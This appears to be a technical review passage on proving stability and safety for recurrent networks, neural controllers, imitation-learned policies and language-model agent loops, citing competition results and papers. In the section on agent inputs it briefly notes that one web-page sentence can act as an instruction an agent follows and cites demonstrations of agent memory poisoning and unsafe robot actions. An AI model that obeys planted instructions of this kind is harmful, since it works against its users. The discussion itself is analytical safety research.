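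The method finds such bounds automatically by searching for a suitable growth rate for each memory unit. The search loosens a bound if the verifier rejects it, and tightens it if it holds but is too weak to prove the desired property. When a layer has several memory units, changing one bound can invalidate another, so an optimization solver proposes all the bounds together.

Jacoby and colleagues tested this on networks that identify which of 20 people is speaking. Each had about 220 neurons, with two, four or eight memory units in each of one or two layers. They checked whether small changes to the input at each step could move the runner-up ahead of the network's original choice. For sequences of 2 to 20 steps, the tool proved that they could not in 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%) and left the rest undecided. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes. On a smaller network,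 a query over 180 steps took 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

Proofs became rarer as the sequences got longer. The bounds grow in proportion to time, but the real states typically did not grow much. In the one-unit example the state does grow, because the unit adds up its inputs. If the unit kept only half its old value, with $m_{t+1} = \max(0, 0.5m_t + x_t)$, the constant bound $m_t \le 6$ would hold forever, because $0.5 \times 6 + 3 = 6$. Bounds proportional to $t-1$ cannot express a constant limit like this.

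Later general-purpose verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT, also support recurrent networks, according to Kaulen and colleagues. However, none of the 25 benchmarks scored in the 2025 competition is listed as including a recurrent network, so the results don't show how far beyond a few hundred neurons these tools can scale on such networks.

### What tools can prove about closed loops in 2026

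*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four reachability tools on 12 control tasks, some with several controllers. In each task, a neural network reads the state of a simulated machine at fixed intervals and holds its output constant until the next reading. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The cruise control network, for example, has five layers of 20 neurons.

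| Task | State variables | Control steps | Time covered | Tools with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 s | All four |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 20 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Same cart, two smooth controllers | 4 | 10 | 5 s | All four |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 10 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 | 10 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, for some climb rates |
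| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 1 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | 1 s | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 20 | 0.4 s | None: it violates its requirement |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 2 s | None: it violates its requirement |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach (immrax's result is unclear) |
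| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 5 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 6 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Robot navigation, robustly trained controller | 4 | 30 | 6 s | All four |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | 10 s | CORA, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 40 s | None: undecided |

Only proofs for the pole on a cart cover more than 50 control steps. The pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent steps make the over-approximations looser. CORA succeeded after reducing the starting range of each variable to 40% of its required width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

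In the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states CORA computed grew very rapidly. The report attributes the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could prove safety only with half the range of starting speeds.

The choice of method made a large difference on the quadrotor. CORA, which uses a curved version of zonotopes, took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN's bounds with Taylor models, split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could handle only starting ranges one hundredth as wide.

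Training the controller for verification also helped. On the navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one.

Each proof holds only for the model of the loop that was analyzed. immrax models the network as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The single pendulum violates its requirement in that model, although the other three tools proved that it meets the requirement in the original fixed-interval version. In the collision avoidance task, the tools fixed how the pilot responds to each advisory, but the full requirement covers every permitted response.

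The competition reused its 2025 tasks, and the list of solved cases hardly changed. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

### Larger networks outside a loop

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they only have to bound a single pass. The largest benchmark network in VNN-COMP 2025 was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Its test questions allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Another benchmark has image generators with up to 68 million weights but only five inputs.

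Transformers are harder because attention multiplies computed quantities together. Suppose two numbers both lie between −1 and 1. When both are zero, their product is 0, but the best linear lower bounds on the product give −1. Every such multiplication adds a similar error.

The competition's two image-classifying transformers are therefore very small, with two and three layers, three attention heads per layer and 68,000 to 76,000 weights. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The task is to prove that changing each color value by at most 1/255 of its range cannot change the classification. A small language model such as SmolLM2-135M has about 1,800 times as many weights, and it runs once for every token it writes.

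### From a finite check to an unlimited run

Reachability analysis can stop once it finds an invariant set, which is a set the system cannot leave. It can find one by comparing the sets it computes for successive steps. If $\hat R_{t+1}$ lies inside $\hat R_t$, then $\hat R_t$ is invariant. If the sets up to step $t$ are also all safe, the system is safe for a run of any length.

Chaudhury and colleagues used this to prove that a simulated vehicle stays near its goal. From step 22 onward, their training penalized any change from one computed set to the next. The set at step 23 then lay inside the set at step 22, so the vehicle never leaves that region. The region spans about 5.5 units in one direction and 1 in the other.

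A set can match one from any earlier step, not just the previous step. If the set at step 30 lies inside the set at step 10, the sets from steps 10 to 29 contain every state the system can reach from step 10 onward. In the rotation example, a zonotope returns to the original square after two steps, which completes the proof for all time. The boxes double in width over the same two steps and never give a match.

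The argument holds only if the transition map and the range of inputs stay the same. If the plant wears out or new kinds of disturbance appear, the check at step 22 no longer covers step 10,000.

Without an invariant set, the wrapping effect is the main obstacle to bounding long episodes. If the true set stays the same size and each step makes the computed set 1% wider, the computed set is 1.6 times as wide as the true set after 50 steps and about $10^{43}$ times as wide after 10,000. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. CORA needed 227 seconds for 500 steps of the pole on a cart, and at that rate 10,000 steps would take about 76 minutes.

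Lyapunov functions also provide invariant sets, and contraction can keep computed sets from growing, but only if it shrinks them by more than the loose bounds widen them. For example, a system whose state is a single number might shrink that number by 5% per step and receive disturbances of up to 0.01. Starting from zero, the state never exceeds 0.2 in size. If the tool's bounds widen the set by 3% per step, the combined factor is $0.95 \times 1.03 = 0.9785$, and the smallest interval that passes the check extends to 0.47 on either side of zero. If they widen it by 6%, the factor is 1.007 and no interval passes.

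A system that keeps half of an input's effect for 10,000 steps has $\lambda \approx 0.99993$, so its bounds could widen the set by at most 0.007% per step. The one-bit memory unit $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$ avoids this requirement because it maps the interval $[0.5, 1]$ into $[0.76, 0.97]$. One step of reachability analysis therefore proves that the unit keeps its bit forever, even with an error of up to 0.03 at every step.

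## Compounding errors when a policy acts on its own results

Reachability tools need a finished controller and equations for the system it controls. Many developers lack those equations and instead train a controller on an expert's demonstrations. Before the controller runs on its own, they can measure only how well it copies the expert, which poorly predicts its behavior over a long episode.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a function that maps the current state to an action $u$. If the plant follows $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, u_t)$, the closed-loop transition map is $\phi(h) = f(h, \pi(h))$, so different policies acting on the same plant form different recurrent systems. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a human driver. In its simplest form, *behavior cloning*, the policy learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Its *training error* is its average error in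 states the expert visited. Its *execution error* is how much worse its own runs score on the task than the expert's.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a driving game in which a simple linear model predicted a human's steering well, including on data held out from training, but soon drove the car off the road. After a small steering mistake moved the car away from the middle of the road, the model received images unlike those in training, so the next mistake was more likely.

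### From ε to T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the upper bound on this damage grows with the square of the run length. The per-step error $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability of a mistake at step $t$.

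Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that nothing is known about its states, so in the worst case it pays the full cost at each of the $T-t+1$ remaining steps, including step $t$. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\text{execution error} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon.$$

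For $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the learner would make one mistake per run on average if mistakes did not affect later steps. The bound is 1,000, the highest cost a run can have, so it guarantees nothing. If each step carries the same risk and the first mistake ruins the rest of the run, the expected cost is 368.

Errors can accumulate even when they sometimes cancel. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous output. His formula for the expected number of mistakes is the one for a single bit that flips with each error, so a wrong output stays wrong until the next error. With the same $T$ and $\varepsilon$, the formula gives 284 expected mistakes.

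### Correcting the learner in the states it visits

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing data by letting the current policy act and recording what the expert would have done in each state the policy reaches. Each round then trains a new policy on all the data collected so far, and that policy acts in the next round.

The guarantee depends on how costly a single mistake is. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Compare a run in which the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert the rest with a run in which the learner controls one step more. The two differ in cost only if the learner errs at that extra step, and then by at most $u$. Going from all expert to all learner takes $T$ such changes, so

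$$\text{execution error} \le uT\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the *learner's* states. If an expert driver can always undo a mistake at a total cost of 5, the bound for $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ is 5 instead of 1,000. This is the *recoverability* condition. On a cliff road, where one mistake can cost the whole run, $u$ is about $T$ and the bound is back at $T^2\varepsilon$.

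Ross and colleagues prove that about $uT$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for at least one of DAgger's policies to satisfy this bound with an added constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, so the method cannot help if no available policy copies the expert well on those states. The proof assumes a learning method whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy.

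One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps of expert data, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds with one lap of data each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further away, so its data did not show how to get free.

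The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the model read a word letter by letter and used its prediction for the previous letter as an extra input. Accuracy rose from 83.6% with ordinary training to 85.5% with DAgger. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes could not change.

### How log-loss can remove the dependence on run length

Behavior cloning can do better than $T^2\varepsilon$ suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze training with *log-loss*, which adds up $\log(1/\pi(u_t \mid h_t))$ over all recorded steps and so penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Language models train on the same loss. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

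$$\text{execution error} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrated runs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. The run length $T$ does not appear. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.01$, about 15,300 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 1% of $R$, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000.

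The proof uses the probability $\rho$ that the learner and expert disagree at least once during a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. An error measured on the expert's runs therefore applies to the learner's runs without an extra factor of $T$, and the loss is at most $R\rho$.

This is consistent with the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, which holds $\varepsilon$ fixed. If mistakes are spread evenly, a 1% chance of making any mistake in 1,000 steps requires a per-step error of about 0.00001, one hundredth of the error in the earlier example. $T^2\varepsilon$ is then 10, which is also 1% of the maximum cost.

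The result rests on several assumptions:

- The expert's policy is among the candidates. If even the best candidate has an error of $\varepsilon_0$ in the expert's states, the guarantee for ordinary cloning contains a term $RT\varepsilon_0$, which no analysis can remove in general.
- The total reward is bounded. If every step can earn 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to run length.
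- The policy uses the same weights at every step. With separate weights for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$.
- The expert is deterministic. With a random expert, the error can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, even one that can query the expert as DAgger does, can improve on this dependence on $T$ and $n$ for every set of policies. Interaction may matter more when the set does not include the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies interactive methods for that case because they let the learner train on states from its own runs.

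In experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the same network design as the expert, so the first assumption held. With rewards scaled to keep the total constant, execution error did not grow significantly with run length for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow when the task was to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences.

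### Continuous actions

Counting mistakes doesn't work for continuous actions such as steering angles, because a learner almost never gets them exactly right. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give the simple case of learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the true value on average, but it almost never hits that value exactly, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 by the definition used so far. The log-loss theorem has the same problem, because it requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly on most runs. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can then grow.

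For continuous actions, $\varepsilon$ has to be a distance between the learner's action and the expert's. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that execution error can then grow exponentially with run length even in very stable systems. In their examples, differences between runs fade geometrically in the plant without any control, and also in the loop formed by the plant and the expert. Both systems also have input-to-state stability. Yet for some problem in the family, every *simple* imitator has an execution error of at least a constant times

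$$\min\left\{1.05^{\,T}\varepsilon,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the training error that a good learner can reach with the available demonstrations. A simple imitator chooses its action from the current state alone, has a limited slope $L$ and a limited curvature $M$, and adds either no noise or the same noise in every state. Leaving out the constants and the cap, an error of 0.001 grows to 1 in 142 steps. A run of 1,000 steps would reach the cap even with far better accuracy.

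The theorem covers every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the cost function. But it is a worst-case result. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also has continuous actions, and its imitators did not get noticeably worse over longer runs.

### Two systems that look identical in the demonstrations

The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert. Both have the form $h_{t+1} = A_i h_t + u_t$ with expert $u_t = K_i h_t$. For one setting of the construction's adjustable parameter, the matrices are

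$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},\quad K_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1.4 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.9 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},\quad K_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each plant is stable on its own because $A_1$ has a repeated eigenvalue of 0.8 and $A_2$ has eigenvalues −0.9 and 0.2. Each expert's loop is also stable, because $A_i + K_i$ sets the first coordinate of the state to zero and multiplies the second by 0.2.

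Suppose all demonstrations of this part of the task start with the first number at zero. From the state $(0, y)$, both experts choose the action $(-0.6y, 0)$, and both plants move to $(0, 0.2y)$. The demonstrations are therefore the same for both systems, however many the learner receives. Because the first number stays at zero, they never show how the expert reacts when it is not zero.

A smooth policy that matches the demonstrations must behave near zero like

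$$\hat K = \begin{pmatrix} a & -0.6 \\ b & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the data do not determine $a$ and $b$. In the learner's loop, each step then multiplies the first number by $1.4 + a$ in system 1 and by $-0.9 + a$ in system 2.

| Learner's choice of a | Factor in system 1 | Factor in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (copies expert 1) | 0 | −2.3 |
| −0.25 (best compromise) | 1.15 | −1.15 |
| 0 (ignores the first number) | 1.4 | −0.9 |
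| 0.9 (copies expert 2) | 2.3 | 0 |

No value of $a$ keeps both factors between −1 and 1. Even with the best value, a deviation of 0.001 grows to 1 in 50 steps.

Both plants are stable without control, so a learner that did nothing would be safe, but it would fail to copy the expert's −0.6. Copying the −0.6 makes system 1 unstable. In that system, the first number would grow by 40% per step on its own, and the plant is stable only because the second number counteracts this growth. The expert's action cancels that effect and replaces it with a correction of −1.4. The learner copies the cancellation from the demonstrations, but the correction never appears in them.

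So far the learner could copy the demonstrations perfectly and never deviate. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region of the state space, where the expert's action follows a curved function that the learner can only estimate. Half of all runs start there. In the first step, the estimation error pushes the first number slightly away from zero, and the loop then amplifies this deviation.

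The plant's stability depends on $A$, and the stability of the expert's loop depends on $A + K$. Neither guarantees that the learner's loop, $A + \hat K$, is stable. The learner's error acts on the expert's loop as a disturbance that grows with the drift. The expert's loop contracts with $\lambda = 0.2$, so by the earlier drift bound it tolerates an error that grows by less than 0.8 per unit of drift, but the compromise policy's error grows by at least 1.15.

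### Policies that escape the lower bound

More complicated policies can do better on this construction. Suppose the state is a single number, and the plant multiplies it by either 1.2 or −1.2 before adding the action, but the learner doesn't know which. A policy that alternates between adding 1.2 times the state and subtracting it will bring the state to zero within two steps in either case. A policy with memory can work out the sign from the first transition. A policy that chooses between the two actions at random has a 50% chance of bringing the state to zero at each step, but each failure more than doubles the state's magnitude.

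None of this helps in general if the plant itself is unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of any policy learned only from the expert's runs can then double at every step until it reaches a constant limit. The proof requires the number of state variables to grow with the logarithm of the run length.

They also tested common robot-learning methods on a four-variable version of the stable construction, with 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. The error of ordinary behavior cloning grew rapidly along the run. A *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. Adding *action chunking*, in which the policy picks several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between, improved the diffusion policy further, and the error no longer grew exponentially. Random actions beat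 every learned policy on long runs, because the controlled system damps their effects.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why chunking works. The actions within a chunk are fixed, so the policy cannot amplify a deviation by reacting to it, and a stable plant shrinks the deviation. If the chunk is long enough, this shrinking outweighs the harm done when the policy next reacts to the state.

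The two-system example shows the effect. Suppose the learner acts in system 1 but wrongly assumes it is in system 2, and plans each chunk with expert 2's policy.

| Chunk length | Growth of a deviation per chunk | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2.35 | 1.11 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

With chunks of 15 steps or more, the loop is stable even though the learner's model of the plant is wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks make the loop stable whenever the plant is stable and the policy would stabilize the learner's model of it, however inaccurate that model is. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. With chunks that long, execution error, measured in squared distance, is at most a constant times the training error, and the constant does not depend on $T$.

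In tests on a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate. Predicting more steps without carrying them out mattered much less. The arm's low-level controller tracks the commanded positions, so the system that the policy commands is stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller, and chunking severely hurt its performance.

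### Demonstrations that include recoveries

For unstable plants, the demonstrations have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states spread smoothly in every direction and the expert's loop is stable. In the two-system example, a few demonstrations with a nonzero first number would distinguish a correction of −1.4 from one of +0.9.

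Experts rarely visit such states on their own. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the expert's actions as the plant carries them out, but record the action the expert intended. For smooth systems that are stable under the expert's control, even if the plant alone is unstable, they prove that the squared execution error is at most of order $T/\sigma^2$ times the training error, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The system's smoothness limits how large $\sigma$ can be.

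Noise in the actions pushes the state in the same directions as a learner's mistakes would, because those mistakes also enter the plant through the learner's actions. The noise therefore doesn't need to reach every possible state. It also produces the most data in the directions that amplify errors most.

About half of the runs in this theorem are noise-free. A learner trained only on noisy runs may never see the exact states of a noise-free run, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this can leave an error that more data does not remove.

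On HalfCheetah, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger, although it collected all its data in one round and never ran the learner. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the policy. The injected noise may also be undesirable in delicate robot work.

### A guarantee for the learner's own loop

Training error becomes useful once something else establishes that the learner's loop is stable. Suppose differences between runs *in that loop* shrink at least as fast as $C\rho^t$, with $\rho < 1$, that the loop responds to disturbances in the same way, and that the policy's slope is at most $L$. For costs that change no faster than the state and action do, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that

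$$\text{execution error} \le \frac{C(2+L)}{1-\rho}\,T\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between the learner's and the expert's actions in the *expert's* states. With $C = 1$, $L = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 30, out of a maximum cost of 1,000.

If engineers know the plant's equations, they can restrict training to policies that stabilize it, or check the finished policy with a contraction metric, a Lyapunov function or reachable sets. The certificate has to cover the learned policy, because both systems in the example would have passed a check of the expert's loop alone. Without the equations, engineers need either a plant known to be stable and long enough chunks, or data that show how the expert recovers.

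Lower training error does not replace such a certificate. As Simchowitz and colleagues trained a cloned policy on their stable construction, its error on held-out expert data kept falling, but its performance over its own 32-step runs got worse.

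## Whether a language-model agent meets the assumptions of stability theory

A language-model agent is also a policy that acts on its own results. Like a guarantee for a robot, a stability guarantee for the agent would need a state, a transition map, a distance between states, and limits on what a single step can do. Of these, the transition map is the easiest to write down.

### The agent loop as a transition map

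Let the state be $h = (c, m, e)$, where $c$ is the context, $m$ is the agent's memory store, such as a folder of notes, and $e$ is the environment that its tools can change. One step then runs as follows:

1. The model reads $c$ and gives every possible next token $y$ a score $z(y)$, called a *logit*.
2. The software draws a token with probability proportional to $e^{z(y)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the *temperature*. A low temperature favors the highest logit, and *greedy decoding* always takes it.
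3. The software appends the token to $c$.
4. If the token completes a tool call, the tool runs, changes $m$ or $e$, and adds its output to $c$.
5. If $c$ has reached its size limit, the software cuts or summarizes it.

This has the usual form $h_{t+1} = \phi(h_t, x_t)$, with the random draw and any outside events as the input $x_t$. The first three steps match Farid's definition of text generation. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, uses a coarser step. A template $P$ wraps the current text in a prompt, and the model's whole response becomes the next text: $a_{t+1} = \mathrm{LLM}(P(a_t))$. Tacheny adds that classical stability theorems assume conditions, such as a bounded per-step factor, that nobody can verify for a map like this.

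### A state that grows and is then cut

Stability theorems usually assume a state of fixed size, but a context grows with every token. A size limit makes the number of possible contexts finite, so a deterministic model that only generates text must eventually repeat one. This doesn't help in practice, because with 100,000 possible tokens and room for a million of them, there are $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ full contexts.

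Cutting the oldest tokens keeps the context at a fixed size, but the deleted text can still have an effect through newer text that the model wrote in response to it. Unlike adding a token, summarizing replaces most of the context at once, so it can drop an instruction such as "never touch the production database" in a single step. A bound on the effect of ordinary tokens would not cover this.

### No distance that fits

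The instructions "Do not delete the backups" and "Do now delete the backups" differ by one token. If distance is the number of differing tokens, the two contexts are very close, but after the next tool call one environment has backups and the other has none.

A distance that is 0 for identical contexts and 1 for different ones avoids arbitrary choices. But if contexts are never truncated, two that differ once will always differ, so the system never contracts in this distance.

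*Chaos in reason* states that semantic spaces have no canonical distance measure, so it compares runs using several. Tacheny measures the similarity of texts on a scale fitted to human judgments, and argues that the conclusions depend only on the order of the similarities. The order is enough to tell whether two texts have moved closer together. But the drift bound $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$ also depends on the value of the contraction factor $\lambda$, which changes with the scale. For example, taking the square root of every distance changes $\lambda$ from 0.81 to 0.9.

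A better distance would treat two contexts as close if the agent would act similarly after either one for the rest of the run. Calculating that distance would require knowing how the runs continue, which is what the theory was supposed to predict.

### One token and the per-step factor

Greedy decoding has no finite per-step factor $\lambda$ that holds for every state, because ever smaller changes can switch the selected token as the gap between the two highest logits approaches zero. For example, a change of 0.02 can switch the token if those logits are 5.00 and 4.99, but not if they are 5.00 and 3.00.

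*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) tested this on five copies of a model with about 7 billion weights, which discussed a health-financing decision for 20 rounds. With greedy decoding, every unmodified rerun was identical. The study then added a small vector to the model's internal state at one token and checked whether the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) where the top two logits were close, and in none of 2,560 trials where they were far apart. It changed 43% of the time when the vector pushed toward the runner-up token and 2.5% of the time when it pushed away.

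The researchers continued 15 of the changed runs to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but only three reached a different final decision. Most changed tokens therefore did little harm here, but the researchers selected these runs, so the result does not estimate how often a changed token would alter the decision in use.

Random sampling removes the sudden switch, because probabilities change gradually with the logits. *Chaos in reason* cites a proof that when the logits change, the probabilities change by at most 1/2 as much. At temperature $\tau$ this factor becomes $1/(2\tau)$, which grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches zero. *Chaos in reason* also cites a result that attention has no such bound when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

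Even if a model's token probabilities change gradually with its context, each token it samples is a discrete choice. Suppose two runs use the same random numbers, and their contexts differ so slightly that they choose different tokens with a probability of 0.001 per step. Half of such pairs will have separated by token 693. Once a pair separates, nothing limits how much the runs can differ, as in the argument behind the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound for behavior cloning.

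### Inputs, environment and bad behavior

An agent's inputs are trivially bounded, because the vocabulary is finite and tools can limit the length of their output, but this does not bound the effect of an input. One sentence on a web page can be an instruction that the agent follows. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, cites demonstrations in which attackers poisoned agents' memories and made robots controlled by language models perform unsafe actions.

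A proof also needs a model of the environment. Engineers have equations for a drone, but not for a website that changes overnight or a colleague who answers an email. The language model's equations are known exactly, but Du and Chan report that formally verifying networks this large is computationally infeasible.

Finally, software must be able to recognize the unsafe states. It can tell whether an account balance is below zero or a file outside the project folder has changed, but not whether a report misleads its readers, so a certificate could cover at most the first two.

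### Repetition loops as stable bad behavior

Even if all these assumptions held, convergence would not be enough. Farid ran two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, with greedy decoding on 40 prompts each. For each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a repetition loop within 320 tokens.

Inside a loop, the repeated token has the highest logit at every step. Let $\Delta$ be its lead over the closest competitor. If only that competitor matters, random sampling leaves the loop at that step with probability

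$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/\tau}} \approx e^{-\Delta/\tau}.$$

This follows exactly from the sampling rule, and Farid's general version includes all competitors and all steps of the loop. Physicists use the same exponential form, the Arrhenius law, to describe a particle escaping a well through random motion.

Each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the context, which makes the next repetition more likely. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest lead in a cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At $\tau = 0.5$, the formula gives escape probabilities of 33%, 0.9% and 0.07% at the step with the smallest lead.

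Farid proves that if the lead kept growing steadily, some runs would never escape the loop, whatever the temperature. In most of the measured loops the lead levelled off, so the chance of escape per cycle stops shrinking and escape is certain in an unlimited run. Escape can still take a very long time. At a temperature of 0.40, a typical GPT-2 loop has an even chance of lasting 1,024 cycles. Loops were also harder to leave in larger models. The temperature at which half of them survive 16 cycles rose from 0.43 for a Pythia model with 70 million weights to 0.64 for one with a billion.

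Farid tried to control the loops by changing the sampling. Raising the temperature whenever a loop began cut looping outputs from 68% to 6%, but 94% of outputs were still repetitive. Returning to the loop's first token and resampling removed every exact loop, but 91% of outputs were still repetitive. A fixed temperature of 0.8 produced 82% coherent text, and no method did better. Farid attributes these results to the controllers acting on the randomness, while the trap is stored in the context.

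Other traps don't repeat exactly. Farid gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, 18 math problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens each. In 13 of the 18 attempts at a temperature of 0.2, the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it ran out of tokens. It never looped exactly, so a detector for exact repetition would have missed all 13.

### Exponents and regimes measured on language models

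Farid's review also lists weaknesses in the comparison with classical dynamics. A pass through a model's layers has only about 6 to 100 steps, too few for long-run quantities such as attractors. The data and schedules change during training, and the context grows during generation. The review rates loop escape as proved and measured, but rates the idea that long coherent text is a temporary stable state as conjecture. It adds that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent that would give the growth rate of errors during generation.

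*Chaos in reason* reports that tiny changes to a prompt's internal representation made reasoning runs separate in jumps, while the runs stayed within a bounded region. One would expect jumps if a difference stays nearly invisible until it changes a token. Attention and feed-forward layers enlarged small differences, while normalization and skip connections counteracted this.

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, estimated how fast small differences grow in committees of five models. At each round, they recorded the committee's average preference among three policy options. They compared runs on 20 versions of the same scenario that differed only in wording or formatting. They estimated the growth rate as the slope of the logarithm of the average distance between runs from round 3 to round 20. Exact reruns were identical,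 but the altered versions diverged in nearly all of the 12 scenarios and often led to different decisions.

They also repeated identical runs through commercial services at temperature 0, and the outputs still varied. On one scenario, the slope was 0.022 per round for identical models without assigned roles and 0.095 for a mix of models. Over 17 rounds, these slopes multiply the distance by about 1.5 and 5, respectively. Such growth cannot continue, because two sets of preferences can never be more than 1.41 apart. Shimao and colleagues present the slope as a practical index of instability and do not claim to have proved chaos.

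Shortening each model's memory from the last 15 arguments to the last 3 lowered the slope in all four scenarios tested. This resembles the tradeoff in contracting systems, where faster forgetting reduces drift.

In Tacheny's experiment, whether the text settled depended on the prompt. A model with 8 billion weights rewrote one sentence about music 50 times. When the prompt asked for a more fluent version with the same meaning, consecutive sentences had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original settled near 0.75. When the prompt asked the model to negate the main idea, consecutive similarities mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and the text never settled.

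Tacheny calls the first loop contractive, but the experiment follows a single starting sentence. Contraction means that the distance between two runs shrinks, so testing it would take at least two starting sentences. The fluent version also drifted from its original despite the instruction to preserve the meaning exactly. The prompt is part of the transition map, so a result for one prompt may not hold for another, and an agent's prompt changes with every tool result.

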